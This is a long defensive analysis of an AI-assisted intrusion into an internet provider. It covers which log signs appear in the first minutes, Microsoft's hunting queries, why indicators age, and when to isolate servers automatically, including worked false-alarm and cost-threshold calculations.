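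Unit 42 describes its case as an espionage campaign. Microsoft gives no motive for the attack on the internet provider beyond access and data, and treats the seven similar intrusions as separate cases. One of those seven victims was a government organisation, but that is too little to link it to Unit 42's campaign. Web shells and stolen passwords are also weak evidence of a link, because they are common in attacks on web servers, with or without AI.

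Unit 42 also categorizes its report under reverse shells, in which the compromised machine opens a connection to the attacker and receives commands through it. A server that cannot connect to the internet cannot set one up directly. The internet provider's network blocked connections of this general kind, and the relay shows how an attacker might respond.

Some AI-assisted attacks take much longer than 13 minutes. *AI Agents Breached an Enterprise Network in 10 Hours* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes a separate Unit 42 case in which AI agents helped an attacker breach a company's network in just under 10 hours. Unit 42 thought even that attack had compressed weeks of work into a day. The 10 hours and the 13 minutes cover different amounts of work, so the internet provider's attackers weren't necessarily faster.

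### How much of the work AI did

The CyberStrikeAI console is the most direct evidence that AI played a part. The task labels are also consistent with AI use, because software running many jobs has to track them, while a person typing commands has less reason to number each one. The overlap between activities is consistent with it too, since several agents can work at the same time. According to ThreatRoundup, Microsoft concluded that AI help sped up the cycle of failure and correction.

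Microsoft doesn't know how the operator and the AI divided the work, and it did not conclude that AI ran the whole attack. Faisal reports that the evidence doesn't establish full autonomy, or even one continuous control session from start to finish. A person may have picked the target, approved each step or taken over whenever the software got stuck.

The familiar techniques don't help settle the question, because AI agents can run through human methods faster than people can (Sabin, 2026, *Rogue AI agents expose internet's frail foundation*).

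Ordinary scripts could explain part of what happened. Attackers have long used them to try lists of passwords and ports, and once the upload path was known, a script could have used it on the other servers. Scripts don't explain the parser repair well, because a script handles only the problems its author foresaw, and this parser needed new code after it failed to read some entries.

A skilled operator could have written that code, perhaps in a few minutes, and a small team with good scripts could have worked on several servers at once. Nobody has published how long the repair took, so we can't say it was too fast for a person. Most likely, a person set the goals and AI wrote and corrected at least some of the code. We can't tell from the public evidence how much of the work the AI did.

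Investigators learn more when attackers expose their own systems. CyberInsider reports a case from Talos, the research group of the network company Cisco, in which a criminal group that used AI tools left a server open to the public. The server held the group's malware, scripts and a list of about 170,000 web addresses to target. Investigators can learn from files like these how attackers prepared and what they asked their software to do, while a victim's logs mostly record the commands that followed. No comparable files from the internet provider's attackers are public.

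Most of the defensive conclusions hold whether the attacker was a person, a script or an AI. In each case, a blocked connection is a useful warning, and isolating one of four compromised servers still leaves the attacker with three. AI changes how often defenders should expect an attack that adapts like this one. Scripts tend to fail when something unexpected happens, and few people can rewrite their tools in the middle of an intrusion, but if software can do it for them, many more attackers will be able to adapt this way.

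There is some evidence that this has begun. According to VPNCentral's *Microsoft says hackers now use AI across every stage*, in March 2026 Microsoft saw early experiments with AI agents but no large-scale use by attackers, partly because the agents were unreliable. By early November, Microsoft had documented both state-backed and criminal use of ARTEX. VULONE's *China-Linked Hackers Targeted Governments Across Asia. We Hacked Their Infrastructure* describes a single operator who ran 66 AI-driven operations in 16 days and reached 48 systems. VULONE sells security software and has an interest in alarming figures, but its count doesn't rest only on what victims noticed, because the operator had left the server exposed.

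## Signs that can be detected in the first minutes

Each step the attackers took in the first seven minutes can leave a log record, and monitoring software can send an alert within seconds if it is set up to. The web shells and the relay also leave traces, but these probably appeared too late for an alert to protect the first subscriber records.

### Six signs and when they appeared

In the table, a shell is a program that reads and runs operating-system commands, and a listener is a program that waits for incoming connections.

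| Sign | Log that shows it | Time at the provider | Before minute 7? | Harmless activity that looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A web application starts a shell | Process log | Probably minute 0 | Yes | Applications that call other programs, for example to resize images |
| That application or its shell reads secrets | Log of file reads, or the text of commands | Between minutes 0 and 7 | Yes | The application reading its own settings, backups |
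| Someone uses the recovered credentials | Database log | By about minute 7 | Yes, just | The application's own logins |
| Many commands run in a short time | Process log | Not published | Probably | Installation and monitoring scripts |
| A new script appears in a web directory | Log of file changes on the peer servers | All three by minute 13 | Probably not | Software updates |
| A server opens a new listener or forwards traffic for its peers | Records of network connections | Not published | Probably not | New services, servers that share out traffic |

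Microsoft's investigators worked from endpoint telemetry, so the provider probably had a process log. It isn't known whether it kept the others.

A web application starting a shell is the best of these signs because it happens early and most web applications rarely need a shell. They answer requests by running their own code and querying a database. The process log records which program started each new program, so a single entry is enough for an alert.

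Some applications start shells for legitimate reasons, such as converting a document or making a backup. They tend to run the same few commands every day, so a team can list those commands in advance. An intruder's commands vary much more. Watching for shells can still miss some steps of an attack, because an attacker who can run PHP code can read files and contact a database without starting a shell.

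Defenders will find it harder to spot someone reading secrets, because the application has to read the settings file that contains them, often for every visitor. A different program opening that file is more suspicious, especially a shell that the application has just started. If the attacker names the file in a command, the process log will usually contain the name. Otherwise the defender needs a log of file reads, but many monitoring systems record only changes to files.

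A team may not realise that it lacks such a log. Hanley (2026), in *KQL Detection of the Week*, counted 22 detection rules from one week, written in the query language of Microsoft's security products. More than half relied on information that some companies don't log, and rules for spotting stolen Telegram sessions were limited by missing records of file reads. When the information is missing, a rule finds nothing and gives no error message, which looks the same as a day with no suspicious activity. A team can test its own rule by deliberately opening the settings file from a shell and checking that an alert arrives.

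The successful database login would have been hard to recognise as malicious because it was valid and came from the usual server. The attackers' queries would have stood out more in a query log, because they explored the tables and joined records from several sets, while a web application tends to send the same few kinds of query all day. But by the time the attackers were joining records, they were already looking at customer data. The failed logins would have been an earlier warning.

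A decoy login could give a clearer sign. The defender puts a second username and password in the settings file, makes sure no program uses them, and sets an alert for any attempt to log in with them. Harmless activity would rarely trigger it. The attackers at the internet provider tried several accounts, so they might have tried a decoy too, but an attacker who picks the working login first would never use the decoy.

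CISA also recommends watching for fast bursts of commands. Huntress' *ARTEX Intrusions* describes attacks in which the attackers used ARTEX and ran more than 270 commands in an hour, about one every 13 seconds. Few people type that fast for a whole hour. But an installation script can run hundreds of commands in a few seconds, so a high count means little unless a web application or an unfamiliar account ran the commands.

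The software's counting window matters too. An attacker at that pace would run only about 30 commands in seven minutes, so a rule that requires 270 would fire far too late. A rule that requires 10 commands from a web application within three minutes would fire about two minutes after the first. The provider's attackers may have worked at a different pace, and nobody has published how many commands they ran.

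The new scripts appeared on the peer servers, so a defender watching only the first server would have missed them. The Hacker News reports that the uploads came after the subscriber query, although the attackers' activities overlapped. An alert at the first upload could still have limited the spread. Such alerts work best in folders meant only for images or documents, where a new PHP file is almost always a problem. They are less useful in folders that hold the application itself, because software updates also create new scripts there.

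A web shell is harder to find once it is in place. In guidance from April 2026, Microsoft describes PHP web shells that do nothing until the right cookie arrives and take their instructions from cookies, small pieces of data that a browser sends with each request. Ordinary web server logs often leave cookies out, so they may not show the commands. It is not known whether the provider's web shells worked this way.

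Once a relay is running, several servers start sending traffic to a peer they rarely contacted before, and that peer sends similar amounts to an outside address. ThreatRoundup advises alerting on new listeners and on servers that forward traffic for their peers, as well as on servers that contact the internet directly. At the provider, most of the servers behind the relay had no working internet connection of their own, so an alert on direct connections would have caught only the server acting as the relay.

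### What Microsoft's hunting queries look for

A hunting query searches stored logs for a pattern that may point to an attack. Maniath and Jasmin included queries for Defender XDR, Microsoft's security monitoring product, in their account of the intrusion. ThreatRoundup sorts the hunting advice into four searches:

- contact with the attackers' known addresses, or the presence of a known web shell
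- web applications that start batches of shell commands carrying task labels
- applications that go after files containing credentials and keys
- rapid bursts of commands, together with signs of an internal relay

Only the first search depends on knowing this particular attacker's addresses or files.

The April guidance contains a similar set of queries for PHP web shells. The simplest finds every shell started by common web server software or by the program that runs PHP for it. Another finds shells started by background workers, the processes that handle slow jobs such as sending email. Two more search for commands that write PHP files, including commands that first decode the file from disguised text. Other queries cover the restricted shells in web hosting control panels and scheduled jobs that run the same command more than 10 times in a minute.

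Microsoft recommends examining the commands used to write a script rather than relying only on records of new files. That makes sense when attackers build a web shell from the command line. At the provider, the attackers used a website's own upload handler, which can save a file without running a shell command. A record of new files would have been more useful there, so defenders need both command and file records.

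The simplest query covers the programs that usually serve PHP, but it also needs to cover those that run Java and Node.js applications. Some of the seven similar intrusions started in Java or Node.js applications, and the query would have missed any shell that those applications started directly. ThreatRoundup's advice covers shells started from all three kinds of application.

Microsoft also matched the attackers' actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of known attack techniques, each with a name and a number. ThreatRoundup lists eight techniques, which correspond to the following events.

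| Event | ATT&CK technique |
|---|---|
| Attackers get in through a web application | Exploit Public-Facing Application (T1190) |
| The application starts a shell | Unix Shell (T1059.004) |
| Attackers read passwords from files | Credentials In Files (T1552.001) |
| Attackers query business records | Data from Information Repositories (T1213) |
| Attackers copy tools to peer servers | Lateral Tool Transfer (T1570) |
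| A new script gives control of a web server | Web Shell (T1505.003) |
| A server forwards traffic for its peers | Internal Proxy (T1090.001) |
| Attackers send data out through a webhook service | Exfiltration Over Webhook (T1567.004) |

The last row comes from the seven similar intrusions.

A security team can compare this list with its own alert rules to find techniques it has no rule for. The comparison doesn't show how quickly the rules work, so a team with rules for all eight techniques may still learn about each one the next morning. The table has no row for bursts of commands because the catalogue describes attackers' actions but not their speed.

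### Continuous alerts and retrospective searches

A hunting query that runs once a day has about a one in 200 chance (7 in 1,440) of running within seven minutes of an attacker's first command. Running it hourly would raise the chance to 12%, and somebody would still have to read the results.

To be fast enough, software has to check events as they arrive. It can easily detect a shell started by a web application, because one event is enough. Detecting a burst of commands takes a little longer, because the software has to count several commands first.

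Delays in moving the logs can also use up the seven minutes. Suppose that each server sends its logs to a central system every five minutes, and that the central system checks its rules every five minutes. An event can then wait up to five minutes twice. If isolating the server takes one more minute, the two waits together must take less than six minutes to beat the subscriber query. Assuming that each wait is equally likely to have any length from zero to five minutes, and that the two are independent, the chance that they add up to more than six is

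(10 − 6)² / (2 × 5²) = 0.32

The team would miss the deadline about a third of the time, even with a rule that always recognised the attack.

CISA still advises organisations to collect their logs in a separate system that defenders monitor and protect from tampering, because an attacker who controls a server can often change or delete the logs stored on it. Central logs also make it easier to connect events on different machines, such as a shell on one server and a new script on another. Defenders can have both speed and protection if the monitoring software on each server raises the most urgent alerts itself and sends its records to the central system straight away.

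CISA also recommends watching for disabled security tools. The published accounts of the attack on the provider do not describe any tools being disabled, but attackers have an obvious reason to disable software that might report them. A tool that has stopped cannot send an alert, so another system has to detect that it has stopped. If a server normally sends a report every minute, three minutes without one justify an alert, although a restart or a network fault looks the same at first.

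CISA advises looking for outbound traffic that departs from a system's normal behaviour, because the frameworks may contact outside services while exploiting a flaw or removing data. A web server often contacts only a few outside systems, such as an update service and a payment company, so a new destination stands out. At the provider, the blocked connections probably came after the subscriber query, but in another attack the compromised server might contact the attacker in the first minute, for example to download a tool.

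Retrospective searches remain useful for intrusions that set off no alert, including slow ones such as the 123-day case. A team can also use them to test a proposed alert rule by running it over last month's logs and counting how often it would have fired.

### What false alarms cost

Suppose a company has 2,000 servers, and each day 1% of them start a shell from a web application for a legitimate reason. Alerting on every such shell would produce 20 false alarms a day, or 7,300 a year. If the company suffers one real intrusion a year, about one alert in 7,300 would be real. Reviewing the false alarms at 15 minutes each would take 1,825 hours a year, roughly one full-time analyst's working year.

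Many of those alerts would come from the same routine commands. If excluding the commands the company knows removes 95% of the false alarms, one a day is left, which an analyst can check in 15 minutes.

The company could also require a second sign, such as a shell reading a file of secrets within five minutes of starting. Suppose 2% of the remaining harmless cases also meet this condition.

| What triggers the alert | False alarms a year | Share of alerts that are real | Analyst time a year |
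|---|---|---|---|
| Any shell from a web application | 7,300 | About 1 in 7,300 | 1,825 hours |
| The same, without known commands | 365 | About 1 in 366 | 91 hours |
| The same, with a second sign | About 7 | About 1 in 8 | Under 2 hours |

The last row assumes that the real intrusion shows both signs and that the company's logs record them.

Waiting for the second sign delays the alert by three minutes if the shell starts at minute zero and the attacker reads the secrets at minute three. With the two-minute automatic response described earlier, isolation then happens at minute five instead of minute two, still two minutes before the subscriber query.

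Waiting for a later second sign, such as the successful database login or a web shell, would lose that advantage. A burst of commands or a read of a secrets file is therefore a better second sign than a new script or an outbound connection, though the later signs may produce fewer false alarms.

Requiring two signs also means missing some attacks, because the second sign never appears if an attacker reads the secrets in a way that leaves no record. The company could use both rules, sending the daily single-sign alert to an analyst and letting only the two-sign alert trigger automatic isolation. An analyst loses a quarter of an hour to a false alarm, but software that acts on one without review could take a website offline.

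The provider's attackers began by running commands to identify the machine and the account they were using, and ordinary monitoring scripts often do the same. If a company excluded such commands from alerts on every server, it would miss the start of a similar intrusion. It is safer to exclude an exact command only when one particular application runs it, and to review the list of exclusions when that application changes. False alarms also tend to come in clusters. A faulty update could start shells on hundreds of servers in one morning, and an analyst might then dismiss a real alert along with the false ones.

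### Why addresses and file hashes age

An indicator is a specific trace of an attack, such as an internet address, a domain or a file hash (a short code calculated from a file's contents). According to ThreatRoundup, Microsoft published two addresses, one domain and the hash of one PHP web shell from the attack on the provider. Alerts on indicators are easy to set up and produce few false alarms while the indicators are fresh. But someone has to find the indicators first, and Microsoft published these only after the intrusion.

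File hashes go out of date most easily, because changing a single character in a script gives it a new hash. Italy's cyber incident response team has reported AI agents that write malicious code during an attack to get past security software, so the hash of a script written for one victim may never appear at another.

After the attackers replaced CyberStrikeAI on their server with Hounded, their version of ARTEX, an alert on the server's address would still have worked, but a researcher searching the internet for CyberStrikeAI consoles would no longer have found the server. Now that the address is public, the attackers have good reason to abandon it too, and an alert on it may then flag a harmless new user.

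Old indicators are still useful for searching old logs. If another company finds that one of its servers contacted the address before December 2026, it should investigate, even if its own systems raised no alert at the time.

An indicator from one attacker also gives little protection against another who uses the same software. Microsoft names six groups that have abused ARTEX: Storm-0940, Storm-3358, Onyx Sleet, Pearl Sleet, Crystal Typhoon and Salt Typhoon. Each can run its own copy at its own address, so blocking one group's server doesn't stop the other five. ThreatRoundup describes Microsoft's guide to ARTEX as advice on hunting by behaviour, which means looking at what a process does, whatever tool or address is behind it. A rule that flags web applications starting shells can detect an attacker who uses ARTEX, uses CyberStrikeAI or types commands by hand.

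Task labels last longer than addresses but probably not as long as patterns of behaviour. Huntress found that ARTEX left task identifiers in the traces of attacks, and the seven similar intrusions also shared labels. Defenders can search for these labels across many victims. But attackers who can modify and rename a whole framework can probably change its labels too.

Attackers can also change their behaviour, for example by working more slowly or avoiding shells, but this usually has a drawback for them. An attacker who spreads 30 commands over a day to avoid an alert for bursts of commands can no longer reach the subscriber records in seven minutes.

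### What discontinuing CyberStrikeAI can change

On 26 November 2026, ThreatBook announced that it was discontinuing the open-source version of CyberStrikeAI because attackers were abusing it. ThreatBook had acquired the project about two months earlier. It removed the code from GitHub and now offers a closed-source edition only to businesses whose identity it has verified.

The removal does not disable the copies that people already run on their own servers. Before the removal, the project had more than 1,300 forks (copies made under other people's accounts), according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026). Some independent forks remained online afterwards. Many forks probably belong to curious developers or legitimate testers, but an attacker needs only one copy, and the count excludes anyone who downloaded the code without forking it.

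Criminals had at least some of the copies before the removal. In November, the security company Kaspersky described a campaign against educational organisations in Africa and Latin America. After getting in, the attackers used CyberStrikeAI and went from exploring a network to controlling its central system of accounts and computers.

The removal may still put off some newcomers, who now have to find and trust a stranger's copy. ThreatBook sells the replacement, so it benefits from warning that forks may be unsafe, but the advice is sensible because a copy of a hacking tool can easily contain somebody else's malware. Checking customers may also keep new features away from criminals, as long as nobody leaks the code.

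The provider's attackers no longer depend on CyberStrikeAI, and others who lose access to it can also switch to a similar framework.

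## Isolating servers before the investigation is finished

An alert at minute one protects the subscriber records only if the response cuts the attackers off before minute seven. ThreatRoundup advises defenders to treat any shell that PHP, Java or Node.js starts on a server as an incident until proven otherwise, and to "contain first". The advice is from the outlet's own list of steps, which it does not credit to Microsoft.

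Analysts normally need evidence of an attack before they take a server offline. This advice is to isolate the server first and reconnect it only once there is evidence of a harmless cause. In the slow response worked out earlier, investigation and approval took 20 of the 32 minutes. Both are still necessary, but they would happen after the server is isolated, so the attackers couldn't use that time to continue the intrusion.

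### What isolation does to a server and its evidence

Isolating a server means blocking all its connections except those to the security team, using security software on the machine or a firewall or switch next to it. The attackers can no longer send it commands or use it to query the database, but ordinary visitors can't reach the website either. The server keeps running, so an analyst can still connect to it, copy its memory and disk, and decide whether to put it back online or rebuild it.

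Isolation doesn't stop programs already running on the server, and one that deletes or encrypts files may need no further instructions from the attacker. An attacker with administrator rights may also be able to switch off security software on the server, but would find it harder to undo a block on separate network equipment.

Defenders have other options, which differ in what they stop and what evidence they leave.

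| Action | What the attackers lose | What they may keep | Effect on evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the shell | Their current session | The flaw that let them start it | Loses that program's memory |
| Disable an account | New logins with it | Open sessions, other accounts | Very little |
| Isolate the server | All connections to and from it | Running programs, access to other servers | Keeps disk and memory, breaks live connections |
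| Switch the server off | All use of that server | Access to other servers | Keeps the disk, loses the memory |

Stopping the shell is quick and barely disturbs visitors, but the attackers can start another one through the same flaw. Stopping the shell can also destroy evidence, because a Linux program can keep running after someone deletes its file, and the copy in memory may be the only one left.

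CISA advises teams to practise collecting disk images, memory captures, individual files and support bundles (diagnostic data that a product generates for its maker). University of Pittsburgh guidance on FBI investigations adds records of network traffic and domain name lookups. Those records are usually stored on other systems, so isolating a web server doesn't affect them. According to a document that CISA hosts, the FBI often asks only for log files and images of the affected machines, and tries to avoid causing downtime. A company therefore doesn't need to leave an attacker connected for the investigators' sake.

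Copying a server's memory before isolating the server would take too long. At 200 megabytes a second, copying 64 gigabytes takes more than five minutes. Saving a list of open connections takes about a second and is worth doing first, because isolation breaks those connections and the list may show which outside address the attackers used.

If the provider's defenders had watched the intruders for five minutes before acting, they would have lost most of their chance to protect the subscriber records. Some investigators prefer to watch for a while so that they can find every foothold before the intruders know they have been noticed. That can make sense against attackers who have been inside for months and do a little each week.

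The number of servers to isolate depends on how far the attackers have got. Isolating one was probably enough at minute two, but by minute 14 defenders would have had to isolate four. A team that needed six minutes per server could isolate 10 in an hour, while attackers who kept reaching a new one every four minutes could reach 15. The team would therefore have to isolate all the affected servers at once, so it would need to know which ones they are.

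The response team can prepare to isolate servers early by grouping those that share, for example, a database password or an upload handler. It can then use logs to add any server that has contacted the same outside address as the compromised one. If the team is unsure whether a server in the group is compromised, it can block that server's connections to other servers and to the internet while leaving the website open to visitors. This stops much of the spread, though a web shell on the server would still respond to commands sent as ordinary web requests.

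### When isolation is worth an outage

Isolating a healthy server costs money, and so does leaving an attacker connected. Let p be the probability that the alert is real, C the cost of the outage and L the loss that isolation would still prevent. Isolating on a false alarm wastes C, so the expected waste is (1 − p)C. Leaving the server alone during a real attack costs L, so the expected loss is pL. Isolation is the cheaper choice when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, or

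p > C / (C + L)

If the outage would cost $20,000 and isolation would prevent a $500,000 loss, the threshold is 20,000 / 520,000, or 3.8%. The company should isolate the server even if the alert is probably false, as long as at least one in 26 such alerts is real.

The formula counts the outage only when the alert is false, because a server that attackers control has to come offline eventually. Counting it for true alerts too raises the threshold only slightly, to C/L, or 4%.

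Nobody knows L precisely, but a rough estimate is often enough. Halving it to $250,000 raises the threshold to 7.4%, and doubling it to $1 million lowers the threshold to 2%. Of the three alert rules compared earlier, the one that required two signs was right about one time in eight (12.5%), which is above the threshold in all of these cases. The rule that fired on any unfamiliar shell was right one time in 366 (0.27%), which is below the threshold in all of them.

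ThreatRoundup's advice therefore needs some adjustment. At the imaginary company, where 20 of the 2,000 servers start a shell for a legitimate reason every day, following the advice literally would cause 20 needless outages a day at $20,000 each. The advice suits servers whose applications don't normally start a shell, because a single sign may be convincing enough there.

A cheaper response can also justify acting on a weaker alert. If stopping the shell costs $1,000 in lost work and prevents the whole $500,000 loss, the threshold falls to 0.2%, so an alert that is real one time in 366 (about 0.27%) is enough to justify it. But if the attackers have a good chance of starting another shell, so that stopping the first prevents only half the loss on average, the threshold is 0.4% and the same alert is not enough.

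L shrinks as the attack goes on, because isolation can't undo what the attackers have already done. The losses below are invented.

| Minute | What isolation can still prevent | L | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The data query, the spread and what follows | $500,000 | 3.8% |
| 8 | Further queries, the spread and what follows | $100,000 | 17% |
| 14 | Further damage from this one server | $50,000 | 29% |

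An alert that is right 12.5% of the time justifies isolation at minute two but not at minute eight. In practice, p tends to rise as L falls, because an attack that has run for eight minutes has usually left more signs than one that has just started. The right response to an old alert is to look for those signs quickly, since they may raise p above the new threshold.

L may also fall more slowly than in the table. If an attacker's first queries return only a sample of the records, most are still safe at minute eight. How much late isolation would have saved at the provider is therefore unknown.

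The realistic alternative to isolating a server immediately is usually to investigate first and isolate it afterwards. L is then only the damage attackers can do while the analyst investigates. A 15-minute investigation would have allowed almost no extra damage by the intruders who stayed in a network for 123 days, but it would have missed both deadlines against the provider's attackers. The case for isolating first therefore gets stronger as attackers move faster.

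### How well fast containment has worked

Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report 2025* describes the best-known success, a ransomware attack on a global shipping company in February 2025 that defenders stopped in under two minutes. That time covers only the encryption, which the company's defences stopped one minute and eight seconds after it began.

Microsoft also reports that 14 minutes passed between observing the attack and disrupting it, so the defenders noticed something nearly 13 minutes before the encryption started. A 14-minute response would have missed both deadlines at the internet provider.

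Fourteen minutes was fast enough for the shipping company because ransomware does most of its harm at the end of an attack, once it starts encrypting. A response in the last minute can still save most of the company's files. But if a thief has already copied customers' addresses, stopping the thief a minute later doesn't make those addresses secret again.

Microsoft's account leaves out most of what another company would need to judge the method:

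- which action stopped the encryption, and whether a person approved it
- how many machines the attackers had already encrypted
- whether any of the machines ran Linux, as the provider's did
- how many healthy machines the same defences had isolated by mistake

This case is also a single success, and a vendor has little reason to publish an attack its software missed or a time it took a customer's payroll system offline. In the same report, Microsoft warns that important parts of an attack may happen where monitoring software on individual machines can't detect them. Automatic containment can't respond to those parts.

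ReliaQuest's average of four minutes with automation covers more incidents, but the doubts about how it measured that figure remain. A more useful study would follow many companies for a year and count the intrusions that software contained in time, those it contained late or missed, and the healthy servers it isolated, with separate counts for Linux and Windows. These results would supply p and C for the isolation rule. Until someone publishes them, a company can collect its own by having the software spend a month recording which servers it would have isolated, without isolating them.

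Researchers outside the security companies have mostly tested defenders in simulations such as CAGE-2, a contest in which programs defend a simulated network. According to the survey *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a defender built only on a language model, with no retraining for the task, matched the strongest entry trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and error. This is encouraging, but a simulated outage harms nobody, and real networks contain old applications and undocumented connections that a simulation may leave out.

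### Who may act without asking

To isolate a server by minute two, someone has to have approved it in advance, because a manager asked during the intrusion may not answer in time.

Eddy (2026), in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, presents advance authorisation as a main point of CISA's November alert. The alert sets no time limit. CISA asks organisations to write and rehearse playbooks, which are step-by-step plans for particular kinds of incident. It lists four kinds:

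- attacks on public-facing systems
- takeovers of accounts
- abuse of the permissions that programs use to call one another
- exposure of passwords and other secrets

The intrusion at the provider involved at least the first and last of these, so a team with a separate playbook for each would have had to use both playbooks within seven minutes.

CISA also recommends designating people who may carry out containment actions that the organisation has already approved and tested. Testing is as important as approval, because an administrator who has permission to isolate a server but has never done it may discover four minutes into an intrusion that the command also cuts off the security team.

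The FBI gives similar advice in Countershift, a 90-day campaign that began on 30 November 2026, the same day as CISA's alert. *FBI launches new plan to protect Americans from cyberattacks* (Sanders, 2026) reports that all 55 FBI field offices are taking part, with experts from CISA and the National Security Agency. The campaign pairs each of six changes in how attackers work with a defensive action. The first action is to "defend at machine speed". According to *As Threats Evolve, FBI Helps Operators Keep Pace* (gHale, 2026), this involves deciding in advance who can act in an emergency, checking after a warning that every affected system is protected, and cutting off an attacker who has taken over an account.

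Brett Leatherman, who heads the FBI's cyber division, said organisations need to decide beforehand which protections can take effect automatically and who can approve a response that might interrupt an essential service (Constantin, 2026, *FBI Countershift runs 90 days across all 55 field offices*). As an example of speed, he cited attackers who used ARTEX to gain privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target. *FBI's Countershift cyber campaign focuses on thwarting attackers' use of AI tools* (Otto, 2026) notes that the announcement didn't say how common that was. An organisation that planned for three hours could conclude that phoning a manager is quick enough, but at the provider it would have been too slow.

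A company could write these decisions down in a short table. The one below is an example, not the FBI's or CISA's.

| Action | What it may interrupt | Who may act without asking |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a shell that a web application started | One visitor's request | Software |
| Isolate one of several identical web servers | Little, if the others can carry the load | Software, after two signs of an attack |
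| Isolate the only server that runs an application | That application | The analyst on duty |
| Disable a database account | Every application that uses it | The system's owner or a deputy |

The table also needs a column for who may reverse each action, because a wrongful isolation costs more the longer it lasts.

*Examining FBI's New "Countershift" Cyber Resilience Initiative* (The IT Nerd, 2026) collects reactions to the campaign, including one from Keenan Skelly, a former White House cyber adviser who now runs a technology company. She said that nothing about the six changes is new except the speed, and that companies can't move fast "if nobody wrote down who is allowed to pull the plug". She recommends unplugging something on a Tuesday afternoon and timing how long it takes to get it back. That time is also a fair first estimate of C.

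John Strand, who owns Black Hills Information Security, thought the recommendations were solid but said earlier campaigns of this kind had achieved little and mostly reached people who already agreed. He would like funding for towns that can't afford to follow the advice.

### Outages, provoked isolation and nights without staff

An internet provider has more reason than most companies to worry about isolating a server by mistake, because hospitals, shops and people working at home depend on it. Microsoft's 2025 report warns more generally that as AI speeds everything up, defenders' own actions can have faster and larger knock-on effects.

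The risk depends on which machine is isolated. Isolating a router could disconnect a town. The machines in this case were web servers, and it isn't clear from the public accounts what else relied on them. If staff used the application to look up customers, an hour without it would have slowed telephone support. If it also activated customers' equipment, new connections might have failed. A provider can find out in advance what relies on each server by switching them off one at a time during quiet hours.

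Spare servers make an outage less disruptive. If four identical machines run a website, visitors may not notice the loss of one. But the machines also share the same flaws, so an attacker who loses one can break into the next in the same way. The company then has to either keep isolating servers or shut off the vulnerable part of the website on all four.

Attackers could also set off alerts on purpose so that the victim's own software takes the company offline. This matters less if only someone who already controls the server can trigger the alert. Somebody who can start shells on a web server can usually also crash the website, so they gain little from tricking the defenders into taking it down. An alert that a stranger can trigger from outside, for example by sending odd requests to a public page, is a poor reason for automatic isolation.

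A limit on automatic isolations gives some protection. The software might isolate up to five servers in an hour and then require a person's approval for more. This would also prevent it from isolating hundreds of servers if a faulty update started shells on all of them at once. However, attackers who guessed the limit could provoke five isolations on servers they didn't need and then use a sixth. Past the limit, the software could switch to a less disruptive measure, such as blocking new outbound connections.

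This problem is hardest for small organisations. In Zurier (2026), *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*, Harry Thomas, co-founder of the security company Frenos, describes someone at a small water utility who gets an alert at 2 a.m. and must work out what they can disconnect without stopping the water. Louis Eichenbaum of ColorTokens, which also sells security products, says a rural hospital may have nobody watching alerts overnight.

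Software that automatically isolates a server at 2 a.m. may leave it offline until somebody arrives at 10. Suppose the $20,000 in the earlier example is the cost of one hour offline. Eight hours would cost $160,000 and raise the threshold from 3.8% to 24%, so the two-sign alert, which is right 12.5% of the time, would no longer justify isolation. If an hour at night costs only a quarter as much because few people use the service, eight hours would cost $40,000 and the threshold would be 7.4%, so the alert would justify isolation again. Losing a hospital's systems, however, may cost as much at night as during the day.

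Thomas and Eichenbaum both want the federal government to help fund regional teams of responders and round-the-clock monitoring that small organisations can share. Shared staff would help even if they never met the seven-minute deadline, because software could isolate the server at minute two and an analyst at the monitoring centre could release it half an hour later if the alert was false. The outage would then cost $10,000 instead of $160,000.

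When the FBI sees the same attack at three companies, Thomas also wants it to warn a fourth in time to act. Countershift aims to put the FBI in contact with victims sooner, which would make such warnings easier. A warning raises p for every alert that resembles the attack, so a company might temporarily allow isolation on weaker evidence.

Strand advises companies to hire now, including people fresh out of college, before demand pushes up salaries. Roy Katmor, who runs the identity-security company Orchid Security, doubts that hiring can keep up with automated attacks and wants public money for automated defences. They may both be right, because more analysts can shorten the outage when a server is isolated by mistake, but software is still better suited to meeting the seven-minute deadline.

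### Rules, AI agents and people

A fixed rule can isolate a server within seconds, and an administrator can read it beforehand to see what will trigger it. But it doesn't account for legitimate changes, such as a new image converter the marketing department installed that morning. An analyst can find out about such a change, but that takes longer than the 13 minutes the intrusion lasted. Several companies now sell AI agents meant to combine the speed of a rule with some of an analyst's judgement.

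*What's new with Microsoft Perception at Ignite 2026* (Microsoft, 2026) reports that a campaign run with EvilTokens, a kit that criminals rent to steal logins, took about 14 days a year ago. Comparable activity recently took 85 minutes, roughly 240 times as fast, and the number of targeted users grew from 10 to 3,000. These figures compare one phishing campaign with another, and neither timing shows how quickly an attacker moves through a network. They support a need for speed, which rules can also provide.

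The post promotes Perception, a system of AI agents that Microsoft sells. ThreatRoundup's *Microsoft Wants to Police the AI Agents on Your Windows PCs* (2026), which relays reporting by Dark Reading, describes separate agents for simulating attacks, detecting them and repairing the damage. *Microsoft Takes Perception Agentic Security Platform Out of Preview* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that four defensive agents and one reconnaissance agent are now generally available, while other features remain in preview.

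According to Spcnet.it's *Microsoft Perception è ora generalmente disponibile* (2026), the agents triage 80% of alerts. That figure measures how much work they take on, not how often they are right. Even high accuracy can be misleading when real attacks are rare. If one alert in 366 is real, an agent that dismissed every alert would be right 99.7% of the time and still miss the only intrusion. A buyer should ask what share of real attacks the agents dismiss and what share of harmless alerts they pass on.

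An agent could be useful without being nearly perfect. Suppose it checks each unfamiliar shell for one minute, recognises 90% of real attacks and wrongly passes on 2% of harmless alerts. Out of 365 false alarms a year, it would pass on about seven, so about 11% of its warnings would be real, well above the 3.8% threshold. If the alert came at minute one, the server would be isolated at minute three, two minutes sooner than under the rule that waits for a second sign. However, the agent would dismiss one real attack in ten.

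Security teams already use language models for some of this work. In interviews for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), the security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees described using one to triage "impossible traveler" alerts, which fire when one account logs in from two distant places within an implausibly short time. Others had tried models for summarising threat news and writing incident reports, where a mistake is easier to correct than wrongly isolating a server.

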